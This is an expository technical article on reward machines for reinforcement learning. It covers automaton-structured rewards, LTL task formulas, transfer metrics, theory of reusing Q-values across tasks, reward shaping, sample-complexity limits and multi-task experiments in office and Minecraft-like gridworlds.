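# Reward machines and automaton-structured rewards for transferring rules across reinforcement learning tasks

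## What a reward machine is and how transfer is measured

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that computes the reward for a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Usually a programmer writes the reward function and the agent sees only the numbers it outputs. A reward machine lets the agent see the function's structure as well. It has a handful of states, roughly one per stage of the task, and moves between them when certain events occur, such as the agent picking up a cup of coffee. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

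Visible stages matter for transfer, which means using what an agent learned on one task (the source task) to learn another (the target task) faster. An agent that can bring coffee to an office already knows the way there, and the task of bringing mail to the office ends with the same stage. The reward machines for the two tasks show this overlap directly, whereas an ordinary reward function (a "flat reward" from here on) doesn't mark the stage as common to both. How much faster this makes learning has to be measured, and the result depends a good deal on the metric and the agent used for comparison.

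### Decisions, rewards and history

The standard model of an agent's world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. Discounting makes earlier rewards worth more. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.35 if it arrives ten steps from now and about 0.12 if it arrives twenty steps from now. An agent that gets its only reward on delivery therefore earns a higher return by delivering sooner.

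The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For an optimal policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An agent that knows this function can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning, the algorithm behind much of the work on reward machines, learns the function from experience by moving its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) after each step. The estimates fit in a table when the problem is small. Larger problems use a neural network instead, as in the deep Q-network (DQN), and Q-learning is then no longer guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. Q-learning is also "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy from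 steps taken by another. Most methods for reusing experience across stages rely on this.

All of this assumes that the reward depends only on the current step. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door again. The agent should be rewarded for closing the door only if it has already done the other two things. No function r(s, a, s′) can express that unless the state records those earlier events. The best action may also depend on the whole history, and there are far too many histories to learn a value for each one. A reward machine sorts all possible histories into a few classes and remembers only the class.

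### The machine and its event detector

A designer chooses a vocabulary of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the environment such as "the agent is at the office". A labelling function L maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions true at that step, and these sets are the reward machine's only input. Someone has to build L, or the agent has to learn it, but much of the early work assumes that L is given and always correct.

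Given the vocabulary, a reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set U of machine states
- a start state u₀
- a set F of terminal states, which end the episode (F may be empty, for tasks that never end)
- a transition function, which takes the current machine state and the current label and returns the next machine state
- a reward function, which determines what the agent receives in each machine state

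This is the definition in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). The 2018 version had no separate terminal states and attached rewards to pairs of machine states, but these differences seldom matter in practice. In general, the machine outputs a reward function over environment steps, but a "simple" reward machine outputs just a number, which is enough for the example that nearly everyone in this literature uses.

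The office gridworld is a small map on which the agent moves in the four compass directions. Some cells hold coffee, one holds mail, one is the office, and several hold decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The task is to fetch coffee and bring it to the office without breaking anything. Its machine has four states: u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (coffee in hand), u₂ (a decoration is broken) and u₃ (delivered). The last two are terminal. Suppose the agent blunders into the office first and only then finds the coffee:

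| What the agent does | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| walks along an empty corridor | none | u₀, stays u₀ | 0 |
| enters the office without coffee | office | u₀, stays u₀ | 0 |
| reaches a coffee cell | coffee | u₀ to u₁ | 0 |
| walks back | none | u₁, stays u₁ | 0 |
| enters the office | office | u₁ to u₃ | 1 |

If the agent had stepped on a decoration at any point, the machine would have gone to u₂ and the episode would have ended with no reward. In the second and fifth rows, the agent makes the same kind of move into the same cell but receives 0 the first time and 1 the second. The reward depends on history if we consider only the grid cell, but including the machine state removes that dependence.

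That pairing is the product process. Its states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Under action a, it moves from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if the label L(s, a, s′) takes the machine from u to u′, and with probability zero otherwise. The result is an ordinary MDP, and a policy earns the same expected return in it as in the original task, so any standard algorithm applies. It has more states than the environment, though, so a map of 100 cells with two non-terminal machine states gives 200 pairs to learn about. The agent can look up the machine's transitions, but it must learn from experience how its actions move it around the map. Those movements are the same for every task in the same building.

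A reward machine has a finite number of states, which limits how much history it can track. Toro Icarte and colleagues showed in 2018 that a one-state machine can express any Markovian reward, and that larger machines can express a history-dependent reward exactly when it distinguishes histories by a finite set of regular expressions. Regular expressions describe patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition, so reward machines can express loops, conditions and safety rules, but they cannot count without limit. For example, a machine with four states can reward the third coffee, but no machine can reward the agent for visiting A exactly as often as B over an episode of any length, because every new count would need another state.

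### Tasks written as formulas

Drawing automata by hand is tedious and error-prone, and many researchers prefer to write the task as a formula and compile it. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first developed for verifying reactive systems. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- *Next*: "next office" holds if the agent is at the office one step from now.
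- *Eventually*: "eventually (grass and eventually toolshed)" is the task of making a rope in a Minecraft-like world, by collecting grass and then using a toolshed.
- *Always*: "always not near-zombie" is a standing prohibition.
- *Until*: "(not lava) until egg" requires the agent to reach the egg at some point and to touch no lava before then.

Classical LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, which is awkward for tasks that end. One remedy is to use only co-safe formulas, which a finite sequence of events can satisfy regardless of what happens later. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) gives three examples. "Eventually p" is co-safe because once p has happened, nothing later can undo it. "Always not q" is not co-safe because the agent would have to avoid q forever to satisfy it. "(Not q) until p" is co-safe, and it is the standard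 way to include a prohibition in a task that ends.

The other remedy is LTLf, which keeps the syntax of LTL but interprets it over finite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, showed that LTLf is less expressive than finite automata. For instance, a two-state automaton can track whether an event has occurred an even number of times, but no LTLf formula can express this. Their extension, LDLf, can express exactly what finite automata can, but its syntax is less intuitive.

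An operation called progression turns a formula into stages. After each step, it rewrites the formula into one for what remains to be done. A bare proposition becomes "true" if the label contains it and "false" if not. "Next φ" becomes φ. "φ until ψ" becomes either the progression of ψ, or the progression of φ together with the whole formula "φ until ψ" again. This means that either the goal ψ has been reached, or the condition φ has held for one more step and the obligation continues.

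The coffee task can be written as "(not decoration) until (coffee and ((not decoration) until office))", the same pattern that *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses for a Minecraft-like task with lava, an egg, a pickaxe and a door. An empty label or an early visit to the office leaves the formula unchanged. The label "coffee" turns it, after simplification, into "(not decoration) until office". The label "office" then turns that into "true", and a decoration at either stage gives "false". Only these four formulas appear, and they correspond one to one to the machine states u₀, u₁, u₃ and u₂, respectively. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses this correspondence to label each machine state with the formula that remains.

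Progression also shows when two tasks share a subtask. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of "eventually (b and eventually c)" and "eventually (d and eventually c)". Once b occurs in the first task, or d in the second, the remaining formula is "eventually c". An agent that keeps one Q-function per formula therefore needs three Q-functions for the two tasks, and it can use what it learns about reaching c in both. Much of the literature on transfer with reward machines builds on this observation.

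Adding the remaining formula to the environment state makes the reward Markovian again, just as adding the machine state does. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) builds on this with a network that takes the formula itself as input, and gives a reward of 1 when the formula progresses to "true". Rewards from plain progression work only for co-safe tasks, as *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) explains. In the task "reach red, and from some later point on stay on yellow forever", for example, the formula remaining after red is "eventually always yellow", which no finite run of yellow can reduce to "true".

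The alternative is to compile a formula into a machine in advance, and Camacho and colleagues gave a general method for this in 2019. They proposed reward machines as a common format into which designers could translate LTLf, co-safe LTL, regular expressions and several other languages, so that one learning algorithm could work with all of them. Existing software first turns each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which reads labels and accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula. The second step combines these automata into one machine that runs them side by side and outputs, at each step, the sum of the rewards for the formulas that the history so far satisfies.

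An agent that stays in the office after delivering coffee would collect its reward again at every step. To prevent this, Camacho and colleagues add a clause to the LTLf version of the coffee task saying that once the agent has had coffee, it may be in the office only at the final moment. The automaton can also be large, in the worst case doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The combined machine can have as many states as the product of its components, so automata with 4, 4 and 5 states could yield 80. Camacho and colleagues report that the compilers nonetheless work well in practice. Other studies learn the machine from data instead of compiling it from a formula.

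### Measuring transfer

Most studies measure transfer with metrics from the survey *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), which lists five. Three of them recur in work on reward machines, and *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (Azran, Danesh and colleagues, 2023) gives exact formulas. Let h(t) be the agent's average return on the target tasks after t steps of training on them.

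- *Jumpstart* is h(0) for the agent that has trained on the source tasks: how well it does before any training on the target. This is zero-shot transfer.
- *Time to threshold* is the smallest t at which h(t) reaches a level set in advance. With a modest amount of target training it measures few-shot transfer.
- *Transfer ratio* is the area under the learning curve with transfer, minus the area without it, divided by the area without it.

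Zero on the last measure means that transfer made no difference. A negative value indicates negative transfer, where the agent would have done better starting from scratch. At −1, the transferred agent earned almost no reward, while the agent trained from scratch learned.

Each measure can mislead. Jumpstart does not measure learning. Time to threshold depends on the chosen threshold, so Azran and colleagues also average it over the whole range of thresholds. The transfer ratio depends on how the designer sets the reward. In an example from Taylor and Stone, areas of 1,000 and 500 give a ratio of 1.0. If each agent also receives a bonus of 1 at the end of every episode, regardless of what it does, the areas after 500 episodes become 1,500 and 1,000. The ratio then drops to 0.5, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. The ratio also becomes very large when the fresh agent earns almost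 no reward, and one entry in the results of Azran and colleagues is infinite for that reason.

The measures can also conflict within a single experiment. On the simplest navigation task in that study, where destinations change from task to task, the agent without a reward machine had the best jumpstart, 0.28, but a transfer ratio of −0.11. It started well and then learned more slowly than it would have from scratch, so reporting only the jumpstart would have made the transfer look successful.

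The measured benefit of transfer also depends on whether source training is counted. Suppose an agent trains for a million steps on the source and then masters the target in 400,000, where a fresh agent needs a million. Transfer saves 60 per cent of the steps if only target training is counted, but takes 400,000 extra steps if source training is included. Taylor and Stone regard both ways of counting as legitimate. Counting only target training suits an agent that already has the old skill, while counting both suits a trainer who sets up the source task only to help the agent learn the target. They found that most transfer studies left out source training. The formulas above do too, since t starts at zero when target training begins.

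### Three different opponents

Faster learning is always relative to another agent, and papers on reward machines use "baseline" for at least three different agents.

The weakest baseline receives a flat reward and sees only the environment state. On the coffee task, an agent in a corridor between the coffee and the office should walk one way before it has the coffee and the other way after. The flat-reward agent cannot tell which situation it is in, however long it trains, so beating it may show only that the task requires memory. It is a stronger baseline in three of the four environments that Azran and colleagues tested, because the environment state there records some of the progress so far, such as which destinations the agent has visited.

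Another baseline gives the agent the machine state but makes no further use of the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this the cross-product baseline, and it runs ordinary Q-learning on the pairs (s, u). The agent has all the memory it needs and will eventually find an optimal policy, but it cannot learn about one stage of the task while it is in another. If it wanders into the office without coffee, it learns that the office is a poor place to look for coffee, but nothing about how to get to the office later. An agent that exploits the machine can learn both from the same step, for example by counterfactual experience, which replays each real step as if the machine had been in each of its other states. Camacho and colleagues used this kind of baseline in their experiments, giving their Q-learning agent the machine state as an input. Outperforming it is evidence that exploiting the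 machine speeds up learning, but the improvement need not involve transfer from an earlier task.

Measuring transfer in the strict sense requires comparing the transferred agent with one that exploits the automaton just as fully but starts the target task from scratch, so that the two differ only in the knowledge carried over. The transfer ratio includes this comparison when the fresh agent uses the same configuration as the transferred one, as in Azran and colleagues. This baseline is also the hardest to beat, because a method that learns quickly from scratch leaves less for prior knowledge to improve.

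The reported benefit of transfer can depend on the baseline. In the hardest version of a passenger pick-up task, where the pick-up and drop-off points change, Azran and colleagues report that their method cut the average time to threshold by 42 per cent compared with the next-best agent, which already received rewards and event labels derived from the reward machine. Compared with the flat-reward agent in the same experiment, the cut was 78 per cent. The method also collected about 14 per cent more reward over the course of training than when it was trained from scratch on the target tasks. Only this last comparison isolates what the source tasks contributed, although it measures reward rather than time to threshold.

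## What can be proved about reusing knowledge between tasks that share automaton states

The case for transfer with reward machines rests on one argument. If two tasks take place in the same environment, and each has an automaton state from which the rest of the task, including its rewards, is identical, then the optimal Q-function from that point on is also identical. An agent can therefore copy it from one task to the other without loss. The argument is exact, but its conditions are more restrictive than they appear, and it doesn't establish how much training the copy saves.

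### Equal remainders give equal values

Two tasks have the same environment states, actions, transition probabilities, labelling function and discount factor, but different reward machines. State u of the first machine and state v of the second have equal remainders if every sequence of labels yields the same rewards from u as from v, and ends both tasks at the same step. The claim is that if u and v have equal remainders, then q₁(s, u, a) = q₂(s, v, a) for every environment state s and action a, where q₁ and q₂ are the optimal Q-functions of the two product processes.

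The proof compares the two tasks under an arbitrary rule for choosing actions from this point on. Each sequence of steps has the same probability in both tasks because the environment's response to an action does not depend on the machine. The same steps produce the same labels, which produce the same rewards because u and v have equal remainders. The rule therefore has the same expected return in both tasks. Since this holds for every rule, q₁ and q₂, the best achievable returns after taking action a in state s, are also equal.

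A program can test the condition by running the two machines side by side from u and v and comparing their rewards at every pair of states they can reach together. Progression offers a quicker test, because the remaining tasks are equal if the same formula remains in both and both give the same reward for completing it.

Quartey, Shah and Konidaris (2023), in *Exploiting Contextual Structure to Generate Useful Auxiliary Tasks*, use another pair of tasks with a shared ending: "a then b" and "c then b" both leave "eventually b". If the discount factor is 0.9, the reward for finishing is 1 and the agent is four steps from b, then a step towards b has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729, because the reward arrives on the fourth move and is discounted once for each move after the first. Bumping into a wall wastes a step and has a value of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, and a step in the wrong direction has a value of 0.9⁵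 ≈ 0.590. These values are the same whether the agent visited a or c beforehand.

The copied values also help the agent learn the first stage, reaching c. When the agent first steps onto c, Q-learning updates the value of that step using the best value of "eventually b" at c's location. If c is four steps from b, the correct target is 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656. An agent with copied values uses this target on its first visit, but an agent starting from scratch must learn the second stage before it can value the first correctly.

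Small differences between tasks can make the values unequal. "Eventually b" and "b without touching lava" have different remainders, so values copied from the first may lead the agent through lava in the second. If the target task gives a reward of 2 for completion instead of 1, all the values double, but the best actions stay the same. The proof concerns optimal values, but an agent has only estimates. An agent that always started its second stage at a may have seldom visited the area around c, so its estimates there could be poor.

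### A shared next event is not enough

Progression extracts only the tail of a task. From "a then b" it produces "eventually b" but not "eventually a", although an agent whose next task is "b then a" could use both. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a "then" operator to LTL, which lets them split the task into both halves. But the proof above does not cover this kind of reuse, because what remains after reaching a depends on whether a was the whole task or the first stage of a longer one.

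Suppose the office gridworld has two coffee stations. One is 2 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and the other is 4 steps from the agent and 3 from the office. An agent that has learned only "eventually coffee" goes to the nearer station, so the delivery task takes 12 steps and the return is 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31. Using the other station would take 7 steps and give a return of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. The copied subpolicy therefore loses about 41 per cent of the achievable return. Learning when to use it does not help, because it is the only coffee subpolicy the agent has.

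Toro Icarte and colleagues report this problem in their own hierarchical method, which learns one subpolicy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Each subpolicy earns a bonus for triggering its transition, so it learns to do so as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. The method can therefore settle on a suboptimal policy even in small problems with unlimited training. Tabular Q-learning with counterfactual experience converges to an optimal policy because it values each step by all the reward that follows.

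Combining subpolicies preserves optimality if a stage can end in only one environment state, as when a building has a single coffee station. The rest of the delivery then has the same value whichever route the agent took to the coffee, so the fastest route to the coffee is also the best start to the delivery.

On a robot, "the same state" includes speed as well as position. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah-like robot to run back and forth between two points. The hierarchical agent reached each point at full speed and overshot it, and by the end of training it completed about 6 laps per episode. The agent with counterfactual experience learned to brake before turning and completed 9. In a second task, the robot had to run in one direction through a series of checkpoints, so it was right to arrive at full speed, and the hierarchical agent performed best.

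### When the environment changes

The equality also fails if the two tasks have different layouts or dynamics. A reward machine takes only labels as input, so the machine for "coffee, then office" stays correct in any building where a labelling function can detect coffee and offices. Q-values also depend on the layout and dynamics. If a new wall lengthens the route to b from 4 steps to 10, the true value drops from 0.729 to 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, and an agent that acts greedily on the copied values still tries to walk into the wall.

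Very small changes to an environment do less damage, at least with discounted rewards. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call a specification robust if a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently similar environment is always close to optimal in the real one. Similar environments have the same states and actions, and their transition probabilities differ by at most a small amount. Discounted rewards are robust. The guarantee doesn't cover the new wall, because the wall changes the probability of one move from 1 to 0.

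Alur and colleagues show that LTL goals are not robust, using the rule "always stay safe". In their example, repeating one action is perfectly safe, and the alternative is sure to break the rule. Suppose a small change to the environment gives the safe action a tiny chance of an accident each time and the alternative a slim chance of success. An accident is then certain over an infinite run of the safe action, so the optimal policy switches to the alternative. That policy fails every time in the original environment, however tiny the change was.

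### Shaping rewards from the machine alone

When only the machine carries over, the agent can still get some guidance from it through potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. This technique gives each state x a number Φ(x), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from x to x′ from r to

r + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials by treating the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any label at each step. They solve it by value iteration, which repeatedly sets the value of each machine state to the highest total, over all labels, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the value of u₁ (coffee in hand) is 1, since the agent can choose "office" and collect the reward immediately. The value of u₀ (no coffee yet) is 0.9, since it is one step further away,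 and the terminal states have value 0. The potential is minus the value, so Φ(u₀) = −0.9 and Φ(u₁) = −1.

| Event | Machine state | Original reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | stays in u₀ | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 | 0.09 |
| coffee | u₀ to u₁ | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 | 0 |
| nothing | stays in u₁ | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 | 0.1 |
| office | u₁ to u₃ | 1 | 0 + 1 | 2 |
| broken decoration | u₀ to u₂ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 |
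| broken decoration | u₁ to u₂ | 0 | 0 + 1 | 1 |

The agent receives slightly more reward for waiting with coffee than without it, which gives it a reason to fetch the coffee. It also receives a reward of 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration. The method cannot avoid this because all terminal states, including the bad ones, must have the same potential.

The optimal policy nevertheless stays the same, because the shaping terms cancel. Added up over an episode with their discounts, they are

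(γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)) + γ(γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)) + ⋯

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ(x₀). In the coffee task, every policy therefore gains exactly 0.9. An agent that wanders forever without coffee collects 0.09 per step, or 0.9 after discounting. One that breaks a decoration on its first move also gets 0.9. One that delivers the coffee on its nth move gets 0.9 + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is still more than the other two.

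This proof does not imply faster learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ to the initial Q-values. Given the same experience, an agent with shaping and an agent with these initial values make identical updates, and under nearly all common exploration rules they choose actions with the same probabilities. Initial values can speed up learning or slow it down. Values that are too high make untried actions look attractive, and in a deterministic environment the agent finds its goal in a time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Finding the goal can take exponential time if the values are too low.

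The coffee task shows how much the effect of shaping depends on the initial Q-values. In their gridworld experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started all Q-values at 2. By Wiewiora's theorem, shaping was then equivalent to starting at 1.1 in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁. These values are still optimistic, but much closer than 2 to the highest possible values, 0.9 and 1. This may be why shaping improved both plain Q-learning and the counterfactual version in those experiments. If the Q-values had started at zero, the same shaping would have been equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1. The first action the agent tried in a cell would then have looked better than the untried ones, and breaking a decoration would have looked better still. In a continuous world with neural networks, where the equivalence is not exact, shaping made every method they tested worse.

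Even with a perfect potential, whether the agent can exploit shaping depends on its initial Q-values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value function as the potential. Optimal actions then have a shaped value of zero, and all other actions have negative shaped values. The best initial Q-value is slightly below zero, so that the value of the first optimal action the agent tries rises above the rest. For agents that learn a model of their environment, *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a proof that some forms of shaping do speed up learning.

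Wiewiora's result also applies to transfer. An agent that starts a target task with state values copied from a source task is in effect using those values as a potential. With tabular Q-learning and enough exploration, even badly wrong values do not change the policy the agent eventually learns, but they can delay learning it, which is one way negative transfer arises.

### What no amount of sampling can guarantee

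For many LTL goals, no fixed amount of experience guarantees that an agent will learn a good policy, with or without an automaton. The usual standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, requires an algorithm to output a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ, the task and the numbers of states and actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a PAC algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always settles whether it holds.

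Their counterexample for "eventually h" uses two worlds that differ in a single detail. The agent starts in state g with two actions. One leads to the goal h with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second world the two actions swap roles. Until the agent has seen at least one transition out of g, it can only guess which world it is in. The chance of seeing one within N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so any PAC algorithm needs

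N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent does not know p, so it can never tell whether it has sampled enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on these worlds and found that the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose steeply as p fell.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety rules of the form "always stay safe". They also showed that no discounted reward machine gives the right optimal policy for "eventually b" under every set of transition probabilities. For example, one route might always reach b but take 30 steps, while another has a 10 per cent chance of reaching b at once and otherwise never does. The agent should take the first route to satisfy "eventually b". With a discount factor of 0.9 and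 a reward of 1 at b, however, the first route is worth 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05 and the second 0.1. A discount factor of 0.99 would fix this case, but the problem would return if the first route were slow enough.

The sampling result does not apply to tasks with a deadline. For example, "eventually h" could have a limit of 20 steps. If the transition probability p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only about once in 50,000 attempts, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by very little. If p is large enough to make success within 20 steps reasonably likely, the agent will see the transition after a modest number of samples. The result still applies to some co-safe formulas, such as "eventually h" without a deadline.

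Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that simple reward machines with discounted rewards, the standard setting for transfer, are PAC-learnable. Discounting works much like a deadline because later rewards add little to the return. If no single reward exceeds 1 in size and γ = 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01, so the agent can ignore it. However, discounting may also lead the agent to prefer a risky reward soon over a certain one later.

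Another option is to maximise the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that a reward machine with average rewards can preserve the optimal policies of any LTL goal, whereas a reward function without memory cannot. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit has no effect on an infinite average, so a memoryless reward scores a car that visits once the same as one that never visits. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, can give a reward of 1 per step only while the car has made exactly one visit. Their algorithm finds optimal policies in the limit of infinite experience, but it still has no guarantee after a fixed number of samples.

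### How large the gain can be

None of these theorems bounds the amount of training that transfer saves. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that counterfactual learning converges but do not give a rate. Zheng and colleagues prove algebraic laws for rewriting tasks with their "then" operator. These laws help in finding reusable parts but do not concern learning speed. The PAC results are about learning a single task from scratch.

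The two-world example implies that the gain has no general upper limit for undiscounted goals. An agent that has already found the way from g to h in a source task needs no further samples to reach h in a target task in the same world. An agent starting from scratch needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p) samples, which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

The gain from copying can also be close to zero, even when the copied values are exactly right. On a map with 100 cells and four actions, the Q-table for "c then b" has 800 entries, and copying "eventually b" fills 400 of them. But an agent that starts without those values and uses counterfactual experience may learn much of the way to b while it is still searching for c. Copying then saves only the remaining learning, and the amount depends on the map and on how the agent explores.

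## Experiments in which several tasks are learned together

An agent can learn several tasks from a single stream of experience if, after every step, it works out what reward that step would have earned in each task. With a reward machine, this takes little computation because the agent can look up what the machine would have done from any of its states. Toro Icarte and colleagues built several learning methods on this idea and tested them mainly on sets of tasks trained together.

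### Replaying each step in every machine state

The simplest method is called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). Suppose the agent takes action a in environment state s and lands in s′. For every non-terminal machine state ū, the machine determines the reward r̄ that the agent would have received there and the state ū′ that would have come next. CRM treats all of these as real experiences and makes one Q-learning update for each:

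Q(s, ū, a) ← Q(s, ū, a) + α · [ r̄ + γ · max Q(s′, ū′, a′) − Q(s, ū, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, the maximum runs over next actions a′, and the term with the maximum drops out if ū′ is terminal.

Take the coffee task with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all values starting at zero. An agent without coffee steps east into the office:

| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | New value of "east" |
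|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee (real) | u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| u₁, coffee in hand (imagined) | u₃, delivered | 1 | 0.5 |

The cross-product baseline makes only the update in the upper row, while CRM makes both. If the agent later approaches the office from one cell further west, still without coffee, CRM raises the value of that move in u₁ to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The agent thus learns a route to the office before it ever carries coffee, and it can follow that route as soon as it finds some.

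Tabular CRM is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The standard proof for Q-learning still applies because a step replayed in another machine state is a valid sample, since the probability of reaching s′ depends on s and a but not on the machine state. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, study environments where that probability does depend on the automaton state, because the automaton tracks a hidden change in the dynamics instead of the reward. In their simulated gene therapy, a patient's symptoms start to recede once the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order. A step taken before the change is not a valid sample of what would happen after it, so they replay each step only in automaton states that share the same dynamics.

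CRM grew out of Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues published in 2018. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state, whereas CRM has one Q-function that takes the machine state as an input. When Q-values are stored in tables, the two methods make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state and CRM trains a single larger one. They performed about equally well in the one domain where Toro Icarte and colleagues compared them, but CRM is much easier to implement because it only has to add the imagined steps to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that the network learns from.

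### From one task to a list

When the agent learns several tasks, it makes the same updates for every state of every task's reward machine. In an example from the QRM paper, three office tasks have machines with 4, 4 and 5 states, so the agent keeps 13 Q-functions and updates all of them at each step. If it enters the office while its current task is to patrol four other locations, it gets better at delivering coffee and mail. The convergence result extends to every task.

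An earlier method, LTL progression for off-policy learning (LPOPL), keeps one Q-function per remaining formula, so tasks can share Q-functions, as in the "eventually c" example. It finds the formulas before training by progressing each task through every possible label until no new formulas appear. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the number of formulas can be exponential in the length of the task, although this did not happen in their experiments.

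With tables, merging the Q-functions of two machine states with equal remainders saves memory and computation but no experience. If QRM keeps the two Q-functions separate, every step updates both with the same reward and matching next states, so they stay equal if they start out equal. The saving in experience comes from updating every task at every step. Merging may matter more with neural networks, since separate networks start from different random weights.

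In the hierarchical method described earlier (HRM), each real step also trains the subpolicies for all the machine's edges at once. The machine for delivering both coffee and mail has five edges between different states: coffee first, mail first, coffee after mail, mail after coffee, and the final delivery. The higher-level policy can learn to fetch whichever item is closer. The bonus for triggering an edge gives the agent more frequent feedback, but it also causes the suboptimal coffee route.

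### Results from joint training

In the office gridworld, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained agents on four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations, all without breaking any decorations. The agents switched to the next task after each episode. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and far outperformed the cross-product baseline. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but levelled off below the optimum. In another 60 runs, the agents trained only on delivering both items, and CRM beat the baseline by a smaller margin.

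The Minecraft-like world has ten crafting tasks, which the agents learned on ten random maps with six runs per map. The tasks overlap a great deal. Eight require wood, and the ten tasks have only five different final stages: three end at the toolshed, three at the workbench, two at the factory, one with using a bridge and one with using an axe. CRM and HRM outperformed the baseline by much more than in the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues call Q-learning alone "hopeless" in this world because rewards are so rare.

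LPOPL had already done well on versions of the same ten tasks, using neural networks. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared it with a DQN that received the remaining formula as an input and two hierarchical agents with one subpolicy per event. They used five random maps and five "adversarial" ones, chosen from 1,000 candidates because combining locally optimal subpolicies worked especially badly there. LPOPL reached the optimal reward on both sets, while the hierarchical agents fell short, most clearly on the adversarial maps. LPOPL also improved about as quickly at the start as the better hierarchical agent, although it was learning 27 Q-functions and that agent only 8 subpolicies.

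Two variations tested what formulas add to simple sequences of subgoals. When the agent could gather materials in any order, LPOPL needed 34 Q-functions and the best achievable reward rose by 8 per cent. When the formulas also required the agent to be in a shelter at night, the tasks became considerably harder for every method, but LPOPL still outperformed the others.

The metric partly determines how bad the hierarchical results look. The 2018 experiments measured discounted reward with γ = 0.9. If the best policy takes 100 steps and another takes 104, the slower one scores 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 of the maximum. Toro Icarte and colleagues later switched to average reward per step, which gives the slower policy a score of 0.96. HRM still scored lower than CRM in the office on this metric.

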